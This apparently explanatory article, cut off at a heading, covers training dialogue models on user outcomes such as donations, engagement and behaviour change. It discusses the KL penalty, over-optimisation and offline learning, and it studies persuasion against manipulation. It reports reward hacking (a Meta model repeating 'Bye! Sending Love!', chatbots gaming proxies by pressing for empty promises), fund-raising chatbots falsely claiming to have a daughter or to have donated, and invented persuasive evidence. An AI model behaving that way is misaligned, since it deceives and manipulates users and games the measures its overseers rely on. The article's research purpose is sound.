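# Training dialogue models on real user outcomes: persuasion, behaviour change and the gaming of engagement

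## How a dialogue model is trained on what people do

A dialogue model is a language model that holds conversations with people, as ChatGPT and the Meta AI assistant do. Developers usually finish its training with paid raters, who read pairs of replies and mark the better one. A developer can instead train the model on the behaviour of the person in the conversation. A charity's chatbot can learn from donations, a shop's from sales, a health coach's from the number of steps its users walk, and a companion app's from how often people come back. This approach is appealing because it trains the model on results somebody wants, but the model then gets better at changing what people do, and those people would object to some of the ways of doing that.

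### Policies and rewards

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the reply ends. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model is therefore a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply in each conversation. In reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error, such a rule is called a policy.

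The RLHF Book, the online edition of Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The thermostat observes the room temperature and switches the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. It switches at random at first, but over many trials it settles on heating the room when the room is cold, because that choice brought more reward. For a dialogue model, the observation is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the reward is a number the model is trained to maximise.

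In a typical step of training, the model writes several replies to the same message, and each reply receives a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each reply is, so that replies with above-average rewards become slightly more probable and the others slightly less. Because nobody writes an ideal reply for the model to copy, the model has to produce a good one by chance before training can make it more common, which is one reason developers start with a capable model. All replies depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one guilt-inducing sentence tends to make similar sentences more probable too.

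### Preference labels and outcome rewards

In the standard method, the reward comes from preference labels. A rater reads two replies to the same message and records which is better, often on a five-point scale that developers commonly reduce to a choice between A and B. Training needs far more scores than raters could supply, so developers use the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how well a reply would do with the raters, and they use its predictions as the scores.

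Labels are expensive. Lambert puts a small contract with a data company at about $500,000. Labels are also flawed because raters tend to favour long answers and certain kinds of formatting. Raters also reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or the users' interests.

Developers compute an outcome reward from what the user did, said or believed, during the conversation or after it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on Meta's experience to argue for such rewards, because raters follow written guidelines and their judgements may not match the priorities of the people who use the product. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, that user reactions grow with use, whereas labels "scale with labeling budgets". In WildChat, a collection of over a million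 conversations with ChatGPT, they found that 26.5% of user messages tried a request again and gave some feedback on the previous reply, while 1.25% were plain praise. This feedback is plentiful and free, but most of it is correction, and software has to work out what the correction refers to.

The strongest reason to train on what people do is that it ties the model's training to the real goal. A rater can judge whether a fund-raising message reads well, but not whether it will bring in money.

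Replies are harder to compare by outcomes than by preference labels, because a rater sees both replies but a user sees only one. Developers can't know what that user would have done after a different reply. They can only compare average outcomes across many people, ideally people randomly assigned to the different replies.

### How far away the outcome lies

A rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, is the signal most closely tied to the conversation. It arrives within seconds and applies to one reply. Few people give one. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, and that users often gave it as a warm way to end a conversation.

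Continued use, which developers call engagement, is a slightly less immediate signal. It includes how long a conversation runs and whether the person opens the app again the next day. Every user generates this signal without effort, but a person may return out of satisfaction, out of loneliness, or because the last answer was wrong. Han and colleagues could predict changes in the rate of hearts well from the text of the replies, but they warn that retention, or whether a user stays active over a longer period, can be much harder to model.

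Researchers measure stated opinions by asking people directly. For example, they might ask a person to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. This takes the user's time, and some people will give the answers they think are wanted.

A single action, such as a donation, a signature or a purchase, is better evidence that something changed. But actions are rarer, and a conversation that changes opinions does not reliably change actions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both beliefs and actions in the same 10,101 people across Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to argue one side, while others read one-sided information cards. The conversations changed more beliefs than the cards did and led more people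 to agree to sign a petition. The researchers report no significant effect on donations from participants' bonus payments. In an investment task, the conversations affected participants' beliefs and what they did with their money, but not whether they asked to see a financial adviser.

The most distant outcome is a lasting change of behaviour, such as still not smoking after six months. This is what a patient or a health service cares about most. By then the person may have exchanged hundreds of messages with the model, and may also have seen a doctor, changed jobs or fallen out with a friend who smokes, so it is hard to tell which reply helped, if any did. Effects on such outcomes also tend to be small. By the usual statistical standards, a randomised comparison needs about 15,000 people in each group to detect a rise in the quitting rate from 10% to 11%, but only about 400 to detect a rise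 from 40% to 50% in the share who promise to quit.

Developers seldom wait for the result they want, and instead reward a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for it. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) gives the usual reasons: long-term outcomes arrive late, change slowly and are noisy. Proxies have a drawback, however. According to *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023), the more sensitive a measure is in the short term, the less well it detects movements in the long-term goal.

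Still, the short-run effects of ordinary product changes are a fairly good guide to their long-run effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that the two point in the same direction. Netflix researchers looked back at 200 A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare the results. In 95% of the tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook once weakened the quality signals in its ranking for a random group of users, including the signal against clickbait. These users were more active than others by most measures after one month, but less active after two years.

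### Promises and donations

An example with invented numbers shows how rewarding a proxy can select the wrong behaviour. A charity wants its chatbot to raise donations, but the money arrives days after the conversation, so the developers reward the chatbot for promises to give. The chatbot has two styles of reply.

| Style of reply | Promises per 100 people | Donations per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
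| Pressing | 40 | 10 |
| Informative | 30 | 24 |

If each promise brings one unit of reward, pressing replies average 0.40 and informative ones 0.30, so training makes pressing replies more common. If the developers had rewarded donations instead, pressing replies would have averaged 0.10 and informative ones 0.24, and training would have made informative replies more common. A chatbot that starts with an even mix of the two collects 35 promises and 17 donations per 100 people. Once it gives only pressing replies, it collects 40 promises and 10 donations, so its reward rises by a seventh while donations fall by about two fifths.

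The developers counted yeses accurately, but some people say yes to get out of the conversation. People who promise may still be more likely to give than people who refuse, but the charity can't rely on that correlation, because training changes how the promises come about. The same caution applies to real proxies. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to stay, with 8% higher odds for each ten-point rise in the share of messages with a heart. A model that gets users to give more hearts will not necessarily keep more users.

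### The penalty for drifting

Developers do not let a policy pursue reward without limit. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it is the average, over replies the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour replies that used to be rare. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

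This objective has an exact solution:

policy ∝ starting policy × exp(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means that the results still need to be divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof that the policy in the formula does better on the objective than any other. For any candidate policy, the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the candidate and the policy in the formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

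Suppose the starting model uses a style 1% of the time, the style earns 1 more unit of reward than everything else, and β is 0.2. The odds of the style start at 1 to 99. The formula multiplies them by exp(1/0.2) = e⁵, or about 148, so the new odds are 148 to 99, a probability of about 60%. The penalty stops the growth there. At 60%, the style adds 0.60 to the average reward and the penalty is 0.42, for a net gain of 0.18. Using the style all the time would add 1.00, but the penalty would be 0.92, for a net gain of only 0.08. With β at 0.5 the style would reach only 7%, and with β at 0.1 it would pass 99%.

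An actual training run only moves towards this solution and may stop well short of it. Still, the arithmetic shows that the penalty keeps the policy near the starting model without ensuring good behaviour, so a rare bad habit that earns a high reward will spread despite it.

### Over-optimisation

The same formula shows how rewarding a proxy can help at first and do harm later. In the charity example, suppose the model can also give vague replies, which bring 10 promises and 4 donations per 100 people. The starting model gives vague replies 80% of the time, informative ones 19% and pressing ones 1%. The reward is still one unit per promise, and each successive row of the table lets the policy drift further from the starting model.

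| β | Vague | Informative | Pressing | Promises per 100 | Donations per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 19% | 1% | 14 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 33% | 58% | 8% | 24 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 68% | 27% | 32 | 19 |
| 0.03 | under 1% | 40% | 59% | 36 | 16 |
| 0.02 | under 1% | 11% | 89% | 39 | 12 |

Promises rise throughout training, so a developer who tracked only promises would see steady progress. Donations more than double and then fall back, because training first replaces vague replies with almost anything better, and only later replaces the informative style with the one that gets the most promises.

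In over-optimisation, pressure on the proxy "causes the true objective to get better, then get worse", in a phrase that Lambert quotes. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model still earns its reward on new examples, but the reward no longer measures what anyone wanted. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is an old warning that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

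Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used one fixed reward model in place of humans, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and tracked the fixed model's score as they optimised against the proxies. Making a proxy more accurate helps in that setting, where it is an imperfect copy of the true measure, but it would not help the charity, whose developers already counted promises perfectly.

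In a live test at Meta, Han and colleagues raised the rate of hearts by 28% after training on a reward model that predicts them. Helpfulness scores dropped as they put more weight on hearts, and optimizing too hard for them produced a model that kept closing with "Bye! Sending Love!" Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. The Netflix figures are only somewhat reassuring about this risk, because a product team compares a few versions that people designed. Reinforcement learning searches an enormous range of replies for whatever scores best, so it can find weaknesses in a proxy that no designer would have thought of.

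### Recorded, live and simulated users

Recorded users are people whose conversations are already stored, and training on those conversations is offline learning. *WildReward* (2026), for example, describes a reward model trained on 186,000 examples of user feedback in WildChat, without paired comparisons. Recordings are cheap, but they only show how users reacted to the replies they received.

In online learning, live users talk to the current model, developers use their reactions to update it, and users then talk to the updated version. This feedback is about the same model that is being trained, but it comes slowly, and real people bear the consequences of experiments during training.

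A simulated user is another language model that plays the person and supplies the replies, ratings or beliefs. It is fast and puts nobody at risk, but researchers have to assume it behaves like a person. When Akbulut and colleagues generated synthetic dialogues alongside their real ones, manipulative tactics were more frequent in the synthetic dialogues, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently from real people.

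### Persuasion and manipulation

With any of these sources, the replies affect the same person who supplies the reward, so a policy can sometimes earn more reward by influencing that person's judgement than by satisfying it. Whether this is a problem depends on how the policy influences them.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Many philosophers define manipulation as deliberate, but El-Sayed and colleagues define it by the text a model produces and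 its likely effect, so their definition can be applied without settling whether a trained model intends anything.

They also describe the mechanisms by which a model persuades. It can build trust through flattery or mirroring, seem human, tailor its message to the person, deceive, or change how a choice is presented, for instance by adding a decoy option. It can also use plainly manipulative strategies such as social pressure, fearmongering and gaslighting. Some of these mechanisms are more suspect than others. Tailoring does little harm in itself, and someone with a history of burnout may well benefit from hearing the reasons for taking a break. But the same kind of personal knowledge makes fearmongering more effective on someone prone to anxiety.

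Persuasion can cause harm through its process or its outcome. On this account, manipulation damages a person's autonomy even when the outcome is good. Rational persuasion does not damage autonomy, but it can still lead to a harmful outcome. For example, a model might give someone accurate reasons to cook a nutritious meal for a child who turns out to be allergic to an ingredient.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

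Philosophers have not agreed in principle on the line between persuasion and manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main accounts, with counterexamples to each. Some define manipulation as hidden influence, but guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss. Others define it as trickery, which fits Iago's campaign against Othello but fits peer pressure poorly. Defining it as pressure leaves out pure misdirection. Defining it as any appeal that goes beyond reasons would include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may tell a smoker nothing new and still seem fair. Another option is to call persuasion manipulation when it works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons. This list covers most of the clear cases but does not explain what they have in common.

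When a dialogue model is trained on donations, a donation adds the same amount to the reward whether a true fact or a guilt trip produced it. Developers who care about the difference have to measure how the model persuades separately from whether it succeeds, because more manipulation does not always change more minds. Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. On public policy, 30.3% of its messages in the first condition contained a manipulative tactic, against 8.8% in the second, yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many beliefs they changed. A reward for changed beliefs would have given manipulation no clear advantage on that topic. On the health questions, the instruction to manipulate reversed more people's preferences, so the same reward would have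 favoured manipulation.

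## Charity donation dialogues: learning from recorded conversations

The earlier charity chatbot example used invented numbers, but researchers have been training real fund-raising models since 2019. They have used one public collection of conversations in which people tried to persuade each other to donate to Save the Children. A model can learn from these recordings without contacting any donors, but training requires estimating how people would have reacted to replies that the recordings don't contain.

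### The PersuasionForGood conversations

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, recruited 1,285 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paired them for 1,017 typed conversations. They assigned the roles of persuader and persuadee at random, so that persuaders could not pick easy targets. Persuaders received tips and example sentences, while persuadees knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Afterwards, both privately entered how much of their pay they wanted to donate.

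Fifty-four percent of the persuadees gave something, and the average donation was 35 cents. Forty-two percent of the persuaders also gave something, although nobody was trying to persuade them. The second percentage gives a rough idea of how many people would have donated anyway, but arguing for a charity may itself make a person more willing to give.

Research assistants labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence and recorded that 236 of the persuadees agreed to donate. When it came to entering an amount, 88 of the 236 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had said, and 7 gave more. (Wang and colleagues report the 88 as 43%, but it is 37% of 236.) So at most about half gave what they had promised. A chatbot rewarded for agreement would have received the full reward in all 88 conversations that raised no money.

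### How little the strategies explain

Knowing which kinds of tactics a persuader used hardly helps to predict whether a conversation ends in a donation. For *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) had three open-weight language models label all 10,600 persuader turns with 41 strategies in 11 categories. Predicting donations from the categories that appeared in each conversation gave a pseudo R² of about 0.015, where 0 means no better than knowing the overall donation rate and 1 means perfect prediction. Given one donor and one non-donor, a prediction based on the categories would rank the donor higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the persuadee's mood and interest during the conversation raised the pseudo R² to about 0.08.

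Part of the explanation is that persuaders typically used four or five strategies per conversation, so the common ones appeared in both successful and failed conversations. Averages may also hide differences between people. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) reports that appeals to the charity's credibility worked on persuadees who had reacted negatively, and that emotional appeals and small first requests helped a little with those who had refused outright.

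Guilt was the only strategy with a significantly lower donation rate. Petrova and colleagues' typical example is "Kids are dying from hunger every minute", followed by asking whether the listener wants to help. Of the 104 conversations with a guilt appeal, 33% ended in a donation, compared with 56% of the rest. The gap was about 23 percentage points with each of the three labelling models, even though the models often labelled different sentences as guilt.

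Guilt appeals may put donors off, but persuaders may also turn to guilt when they are already losing. The timing of the appeals fits the second explanation. The donation rate was 46% when the first guilt appeal came early, 34% when it came in the middle and 16% when it came late. The rate with early guilt was still lower than with no guilt, but there were only 37 early-guilt conversations and the difference was not significant.

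The strategy most reliably associated with more donations was reciprocity, such as offering to match the other person's gift. Conversations that used it ended in a donation 72% of the time, compared with 52% for those that didn't. Here too, persuaders may have made the offer only once the other person seemed willing. Human persuaders could keep an offer to match a donation, and many did donate, but a chatbot trained on these conversations learns to make the offer without having any money to give.

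### A chatbot that learned to sound like a persuader

Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, trained a chatbot on these conversations and tested it on real people. They rewarded individual replies rather than donations, arguing that a realistic simulated donor would be as hard to build as the fund-raiser itself. At each turn of a recorded conversation, the model wrote ten candidate replies and software scored them. The software gave 10 points to the reply the human persuader had used, 3 to a new reply with a persuasion strategy, and 2 to a new reply without one. It subtracted 2 points for repetition or contradiction. The conversation then continued with the human persuader's reply, so nobody had to guess how a donor would have answered the others.

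The researchers' first attempt at a reward failed. An expert had spent three hours marking which candidate replies were acceptable, and the researchers trained a classifier on those choices and rewarded the replies it selected. The classifier was 79% accurate and tended to favour common sentences, so the chatbot learned to produce them all the time, an example of reward hacking. The researchers then removed the classifier from the reward but kept it for choosing among finished replies.

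Each version of the chatbot talked to 50 people on Mechanical Turk, who could give up to $2 of their pay.

| Version | Average donation | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | $0.33 | 50% |
| With a filter against repetition and contradiction | $0.38 | 57% |
| With the filter and the expert-trained classifier | $0.62 | 72% |
| With both, plus reinforcement learning | $0.53 | 61% |

The version without reinforcement learning raised the most money. With 50 people per version, an 11-point gap could easily be chance, so this is not good evidence that reinforcement learning reduced donations. There is also no sign that it increased them, although users rated the reinforcement-learning version as more persuasive. None of these tests compared a chatbot with professional fundraisers, as a 2026 study of AI did.

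Learning from human persuaders also taught the chatbots to make false claims about themselves. Similar claims may well have been true when human persuaders typed them. In one conversation, the fully trained version wrote that it had a daughter and knew what it was like to go to bed hungry. In another, when a user asked a simpler version whether it had donated, it answered that it had given $1, and the user gave $1 too. A reward for donations would probably have reinforced that false claim.

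The researchers told users only at the end of the conversation that they had been talking to a chatbot. That timing may matter. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the identity a fund-raising chatbot presented and found that the identity people perceived significantly affected donations.

### Judging replies that nobody gave

A developer who wants to learn from the donations themselves needs to know how much a new policy would raise. A plain average of the recorded donations only shows how much the old policy, in this case the human persuaders who produced the recordings, raised.

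Importance weighting corrects for the difference by counting some conversations more than others. In an invented example with single-turn conversations, the old policy gave facts in 25 of 100 conversations, which led to 15 donations, and appealed to guilt in the other 75, which led to 24. The new policy would use facts 75% of the time and guilt 25% of the time. It is three times as likely to use facts and a third as likely to use guilt, so each fact conversation gets a weight of 3 and each guilt conversation a weight of 1/3. The estimate is (15 × 3 + 24 × 1/3)/100, or 53 donations per 100 conversations, compared with 39 under the old policy.

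For longer conversations the weights multiply. The probability of a whole conversation is the probability that the policy chose each of its replies, times the probability that the user answered each reply as they did. The user reacts to the text on the screen, so the user's probabilities are the same under both policies. They cancel when one divides the conversation's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one:

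weight = new(reply 1)/old(reply 1) × new(reply 2)/old(reply 2) × … × new(reply 10)/old(reply 10)

Here new( ) and old( ) stand for the probabilities that the two policies give to the recorded reply at that point. The average donation under the new policy is then

Σ P_new(conversation) × donation = Σ P_old(conversation) × weight × donation

The right-hand side is an average over conversations like the recorded ones, so a developer can estimate it by multiplying each recorded donation by its weight and averaging the results. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that this estimate is right on average, but that its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

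If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of the ten recorded replies in a conversation, that conversation gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and dominates the average over a log of 1,017 conversations. If the person gave $2, this conversation alone adds $2.01 to the estimated average donation, more than anyone could give. If the person gave nothing, the estimate may fall close to zero.

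More data of the same kind helps only slowly. If persuaders tossed a coin at each of ten turns to choose between two styles, only 1 in 1,024 conversations would use the first style throughout, and only those would help evaluate a new policy that always uses it. A log the size of PersuasionForGood would contain one such conversation on average, and more than a third of such logs would contain none. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this problem the "curse of horizon" and concludes that importance weighting suits only new policies very close to the old one. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each of ten replies, the conversation gets a manageable weight of 2.6.

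Language models choose words, however, and the persuaders in PersuasionForGood wrote about 23 words per turn, or 230 in ten turns. If a model were only 5% more likely than the persuader to choose each word, the conversation's weight would be about 75,000.

The method also needs the probability that the old policy would give each reply, which recordings of human persuaders don't include. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests estimating these probabilities from the recordings, and *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) presents a way to predict human ratings of a new dialogue model without them. Neither approach can supply people's reactions to an argument that no persuader made, and the formula divides by zero for any reply the old policy never gave.

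### Estimating the value of a reply

Another approach is to train a model to predict how much a conversation will eventually raise in donations after a given reply at a given point. Researchers call this prediction a Q-value. A reply has a high Q-value if it tends to lead to situations where people go on to donate, so the method can combine a good opening from one recording with a good ending from another. Companies with commercial logs often train reward models on them for a similar purpose.

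The model's predictions go wrong for replies that nobody tried. Suppose a hundred untried replies would each raise 30 cents, and the model's predictions scatter around that figure. A policy that picks the reply with the highest prediction will pick the one with the largest overestimate, perhaps a reply predicted to raise 90 cents. In a game or a live test, the policy would try that reply, and the result would correct the prediction. Offline learning can't make this correction because it uses only recorded conversations.

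Implicit Q-learning evaluates only replies that appear in the recordings. It estimates the value of a situation with an average weighted towards the better replies. If two recorded replies are equally common and worth 20 and 60 cents, an ordinary average gives 40 cents, while one that penalises underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates gives 56 cents. Relying on recorded replies makes the policy cautious, but it cannot find good arguments that are missing from the recordings. Simpler methods share this limitation. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025), which describes training a model to imitate recorded replies more strongly when they earned higher rewards, calls the quality of the logged data "critical".

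### Rewriting conversations with hindsight

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, tried to add the missing arguments to the PersuasionForGood recordings. They used a language model to work out what the fund-raiser should have written, which is easier to see after reading how the conversation ended.

1. GPT-3.5 reads a finished conversation and names three places where the fund-raiser could have done better, with a replacement for each. Software picks one at random and cuts the conversation off there.
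2. Another language model continues from the replacement and writes both sides. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned it on the recorded conversations because models without this training made donors too agreeable. For some conversations they used a version trained on the least successful quarter of the recordings, to get stubborn donors.
3. A language model reads some real conversations with their donations, and estimates what the new one would have earned.
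4. The researchers add the new conversations to the old ones until they have five times as many, and train a small model, LLaMA-7B, with a form of implicit Q-learning for language.

The final policy has the same form as the solution with the KL penalty. It multiplies the probabilities of a model that imitates the data by exp(α × advantage). The advantage is a reply's Q-value minus the value of the situation, and α sets how strongly the policy favours better replies.

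This fills the gap in the recordings with guesses. In four fifths of the training conversations, no real donor reacted to the new reply. Some replacements contain made-up evidence. One persuader had described children in war zones, and GPT-3.5 generated a version that added a Syrian boy named Ahmad who could now attend school thanks to donors. The reward in step 3 estimates how much money such a story would raise, without accounting for whether it is true.

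Hong and colleagues tested six chatbots on 15 people. Each person talked to each chatbot three times, in random order and without knowing which was which, for up to ten turns. (That would make 18 conversations per person, but the paper gives nine.) The reward was how much of $2 the person agreed to donate, and they could keep the rest. The researchers also ran 400 conversations per chatbot with GPT-3.5 playing a philanthropic, caring, unfriendly or sceptical donor.

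| Chatbot | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Offline learning on hindsight regenerations | $0.57 | $0.85 |
| Offline learning on dialogues GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| GPT-3.5, told to choose a strategy at each turn | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, with a search over possible strategies | $0.42 | $0.35 |
| Imitation of the best regenerated dialogues | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Imitation of the best recorded dialogues | $0.31 | $0.42 |

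Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the method "greatly outperforms" earlier chatbots with real people. Its average donation was five cents higher than the next best, with a standard deviation of 75 cents. Even if all 45 conversations were independent, the margin of error on that average would be more than 20 cents either way. The method did significantly better with simulated users, half of whom were unfriendly or sceptical. Hong and colleagues credit it with addressing a sceptic's concerns where the GPT-3.5 chatbots gave up. In one sample dialogue, it tells a parent who is short of time that it has children of its own and that it is painful to see them suffer.

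They applied the same method to mental health support, starting from 1,053 recorded conversations between a person in distress and a supporter. The person had rated the strength of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, and the reward was the drop in that rating. Fifteen people again talked to each chatbot three times, this time for up to 15 turns. The average drop was 1.7 points with hindsight regeneration, 1.4 with imitation of the best regenerated dialogues, and 1.1 or 1.2 with the other three chatbots. Hindsight regeneration had a larger lead in helpfulness, rated 4.2 out of 5 against 3.4 for the next best, and its sample dialogue contains practical suggestions where others offer mostly sympathy.

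These results are more encouraging than the donation results, but it is unclear whether the ratings measured participants' own distress. Participants chose a problem from the original conversations, such as depression or a job crisis, and discussed it with every chatbot. Someone acting out a job crisis can report feeling better without having felt bad. A rating at the end of a chat also doesn't measure how the person feels the following week.

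### A penalty for changing one's mind

Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, built the gap between promises and donations into the reward:

reward = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

At each turn the system picks one of 27 strategies and then looks for a fitting sentence among those the human persuaders wrote. It bases the choice on the conversation so far and on an estimate of the user's personality, which it updates after every exchange. Such estimates are possible because participants in PersuasionForGood filled in personality questionnaires before they talked.

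If each term ran from 0 to 1, these weights would still reward the system for extracting an empty promise. The reward would be 0.8 when a person promised and gave the maximum, 0 when they refused, and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 when they promised and gave nothing. The penalty would need a weight above 0.4 to make an empty promise score lower than a refusal.

Training also required rewards for conversations that never took place, so Zeng and colleagues trained three small models to predict the terms of the reward from the text. The models explained 15.5% of the variation (R²) in donations, 6.3% in changes of mind and 1.5% in agreement. The figure for agreement was not significantly above zero, but agreement has the same weight in the reward as the donation.

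The donation records also need care. Participants earned $2 for the task, and Zeng and colleagues count any larger donation as $2. Petrova and colleagues report an average of $2.17 for the same conversations, far above Wang and colleagues' 35 cents, so some recorded amounts must be more than participants could have paid from their earnings.

A language model, Mistral, played the donor in training and testing. In the sample dialogue, the simulated donor agrees to give, then slips into the fund-raiser's role, asking the fund-raiser whether $2 would "feel comfortable" and explaining how many children it would feed. Versions of the system with personality estimates generally earned more predicted reward, and the penalty was associated with fewer predicted changes of mind. These scores came from the same weak predictors that supplied the training reward, as the researchers acknowledge, and no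 real person took part. It is still unknown whether the penalty makes people keep more promises.

### Persuading people to leave a wildfire

A charity can try out a bad chatbot on a few donors, but an experimental reply during a wildfire could get someone killed. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026), presented at the dialogue conference SIGDIAL, describes a system that learns offline to persuade reluctant residents to evacuate. Zhang and colleagues write in their slides that there is "no live wildfire to explore". The system learned from recordings of an earlier simulation in which volunteers played the emergency operator and experimenters played the residents.

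A few hundred dialogues were too few to learn which words to write, so the system chooses among five strategies at each turn. A language model then writes the reply from a description of the chosen strategy and examples of its use. Ten choices among five strategies are far easier to learn from recordings than 230 choices among thousands of words. The reward is 1 if the resident agrees to leave and 0 otherwise, and implicit Q-learning estimates each strategy's value from the resident's latest messages.

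Each strategy comes from conversations with one resident, such as Lindsay, who is babysitting two children, or Bob, who wants to keep working. Every turn in the training data is paired with the strategy for that conversation's resident, so the recordings don't show how Bob would react to Lindsay's strategy. A strategy may score well because its resident was easy to persuade. Lindsay agreed in all 12 of her conversations with human operators, and Bob agreed in 20 of his 26.

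In tests with people playing the residents, the system persuaded them in 79% of conversations, averaged over nine characters. The same language model without recorded examples persuaded them in 74%, and one with examples but no choice of strategy in 68%. The raw counts were 44, 42 and 35 conversations out of 54, so the system succeeded in two more conversations than the plain model.

In an earlier test with simulated residents, the system had come last, at 63% against 81% and 78%. After the human test, Zhang and colleagues gave each simulated resident an explicit obstacle to leaving and gave their system fuller descriptions of the strategies. The system then came first, at 92%. The new simulation's results match the human results, but the researchers had used those human results to design it.

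Human operators did better than any of the language models. With the four characters that both groups faced, the operators persuaded residents in 89% of conversations, compared with 72% for the three language-model versions combined. However, experimenters played the residents for one group and paid participants played them for the other. The difference came mostly from residents who needed practical help. One of them, Ross, is stranded on the road with elderly passengers, some of whom cannot walk far. A human operator told him a van was coming, and he agreed within seven turns. A language model told him that rescue units were overwhelmed and he would have to evacuate on his own, and the call ended after 15 turns without an agreement.

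## Coaching people to quit smoking and walk more: rewarding a change the user asked for

Someone who signs up with a coach to stop smoking has asked to be persuaded, unlike the residents in the wildfire study, who wanted to stay at home, or the people in the charity conversations, who hadn't asked for a fund-raiser. So a coach that gets better at persuading ought to be good for the user too. Researchers have mostly tested this idea with simple systems that choose from a few kinds of ready-made message. Like a dialogue model, these systems learn from what people report or do afterwards, and some trials have counted people's steps for months.

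### A coach for people preparing to quit

Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022), in *Addressing people’s current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, built a text-based coach called Sam for daily smokers who were considering or preparing to quit. In each of up to five conversations, a few days apart, Sam suggested a small activity, such as writing down and ranking reasons for quitting. Half the activities concerned exercise, because becoming more active may make quitting easier. Sam then tried to motivate the person to do the activity, and in the next conversation asked how much effort they had put into it, from 0 to 10.

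Sam had five strategies. It could cite experts, mention what similar people think, or remind the person of their decision to quit. It could ask the person for a plan of the form "If this happens, I will do the activity". It could also leave out persuasion.

The choice depended on the person's state, a short description of their situation. Before each attempt, people answered questions about their capability, opportunity and motivation. The researchers reduced the answers to three features, each either above or below average, which gives eight possible states. In one version of the coach, the features were whether people thought the activity was a good thing to do, whether they thought they could do it, and whether they knew why it was important.

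The reward compared a person's effort *e* with the average effort *m*:

reward = e/m − 1 if e is below average

reward = (e − m)/(10 − m) if e is above average

No effort earns −1, average effort 0 and the greatest possible effort 1. With an average of 5.5, an effort of 7 earns 0.33.

### Counting later rewards

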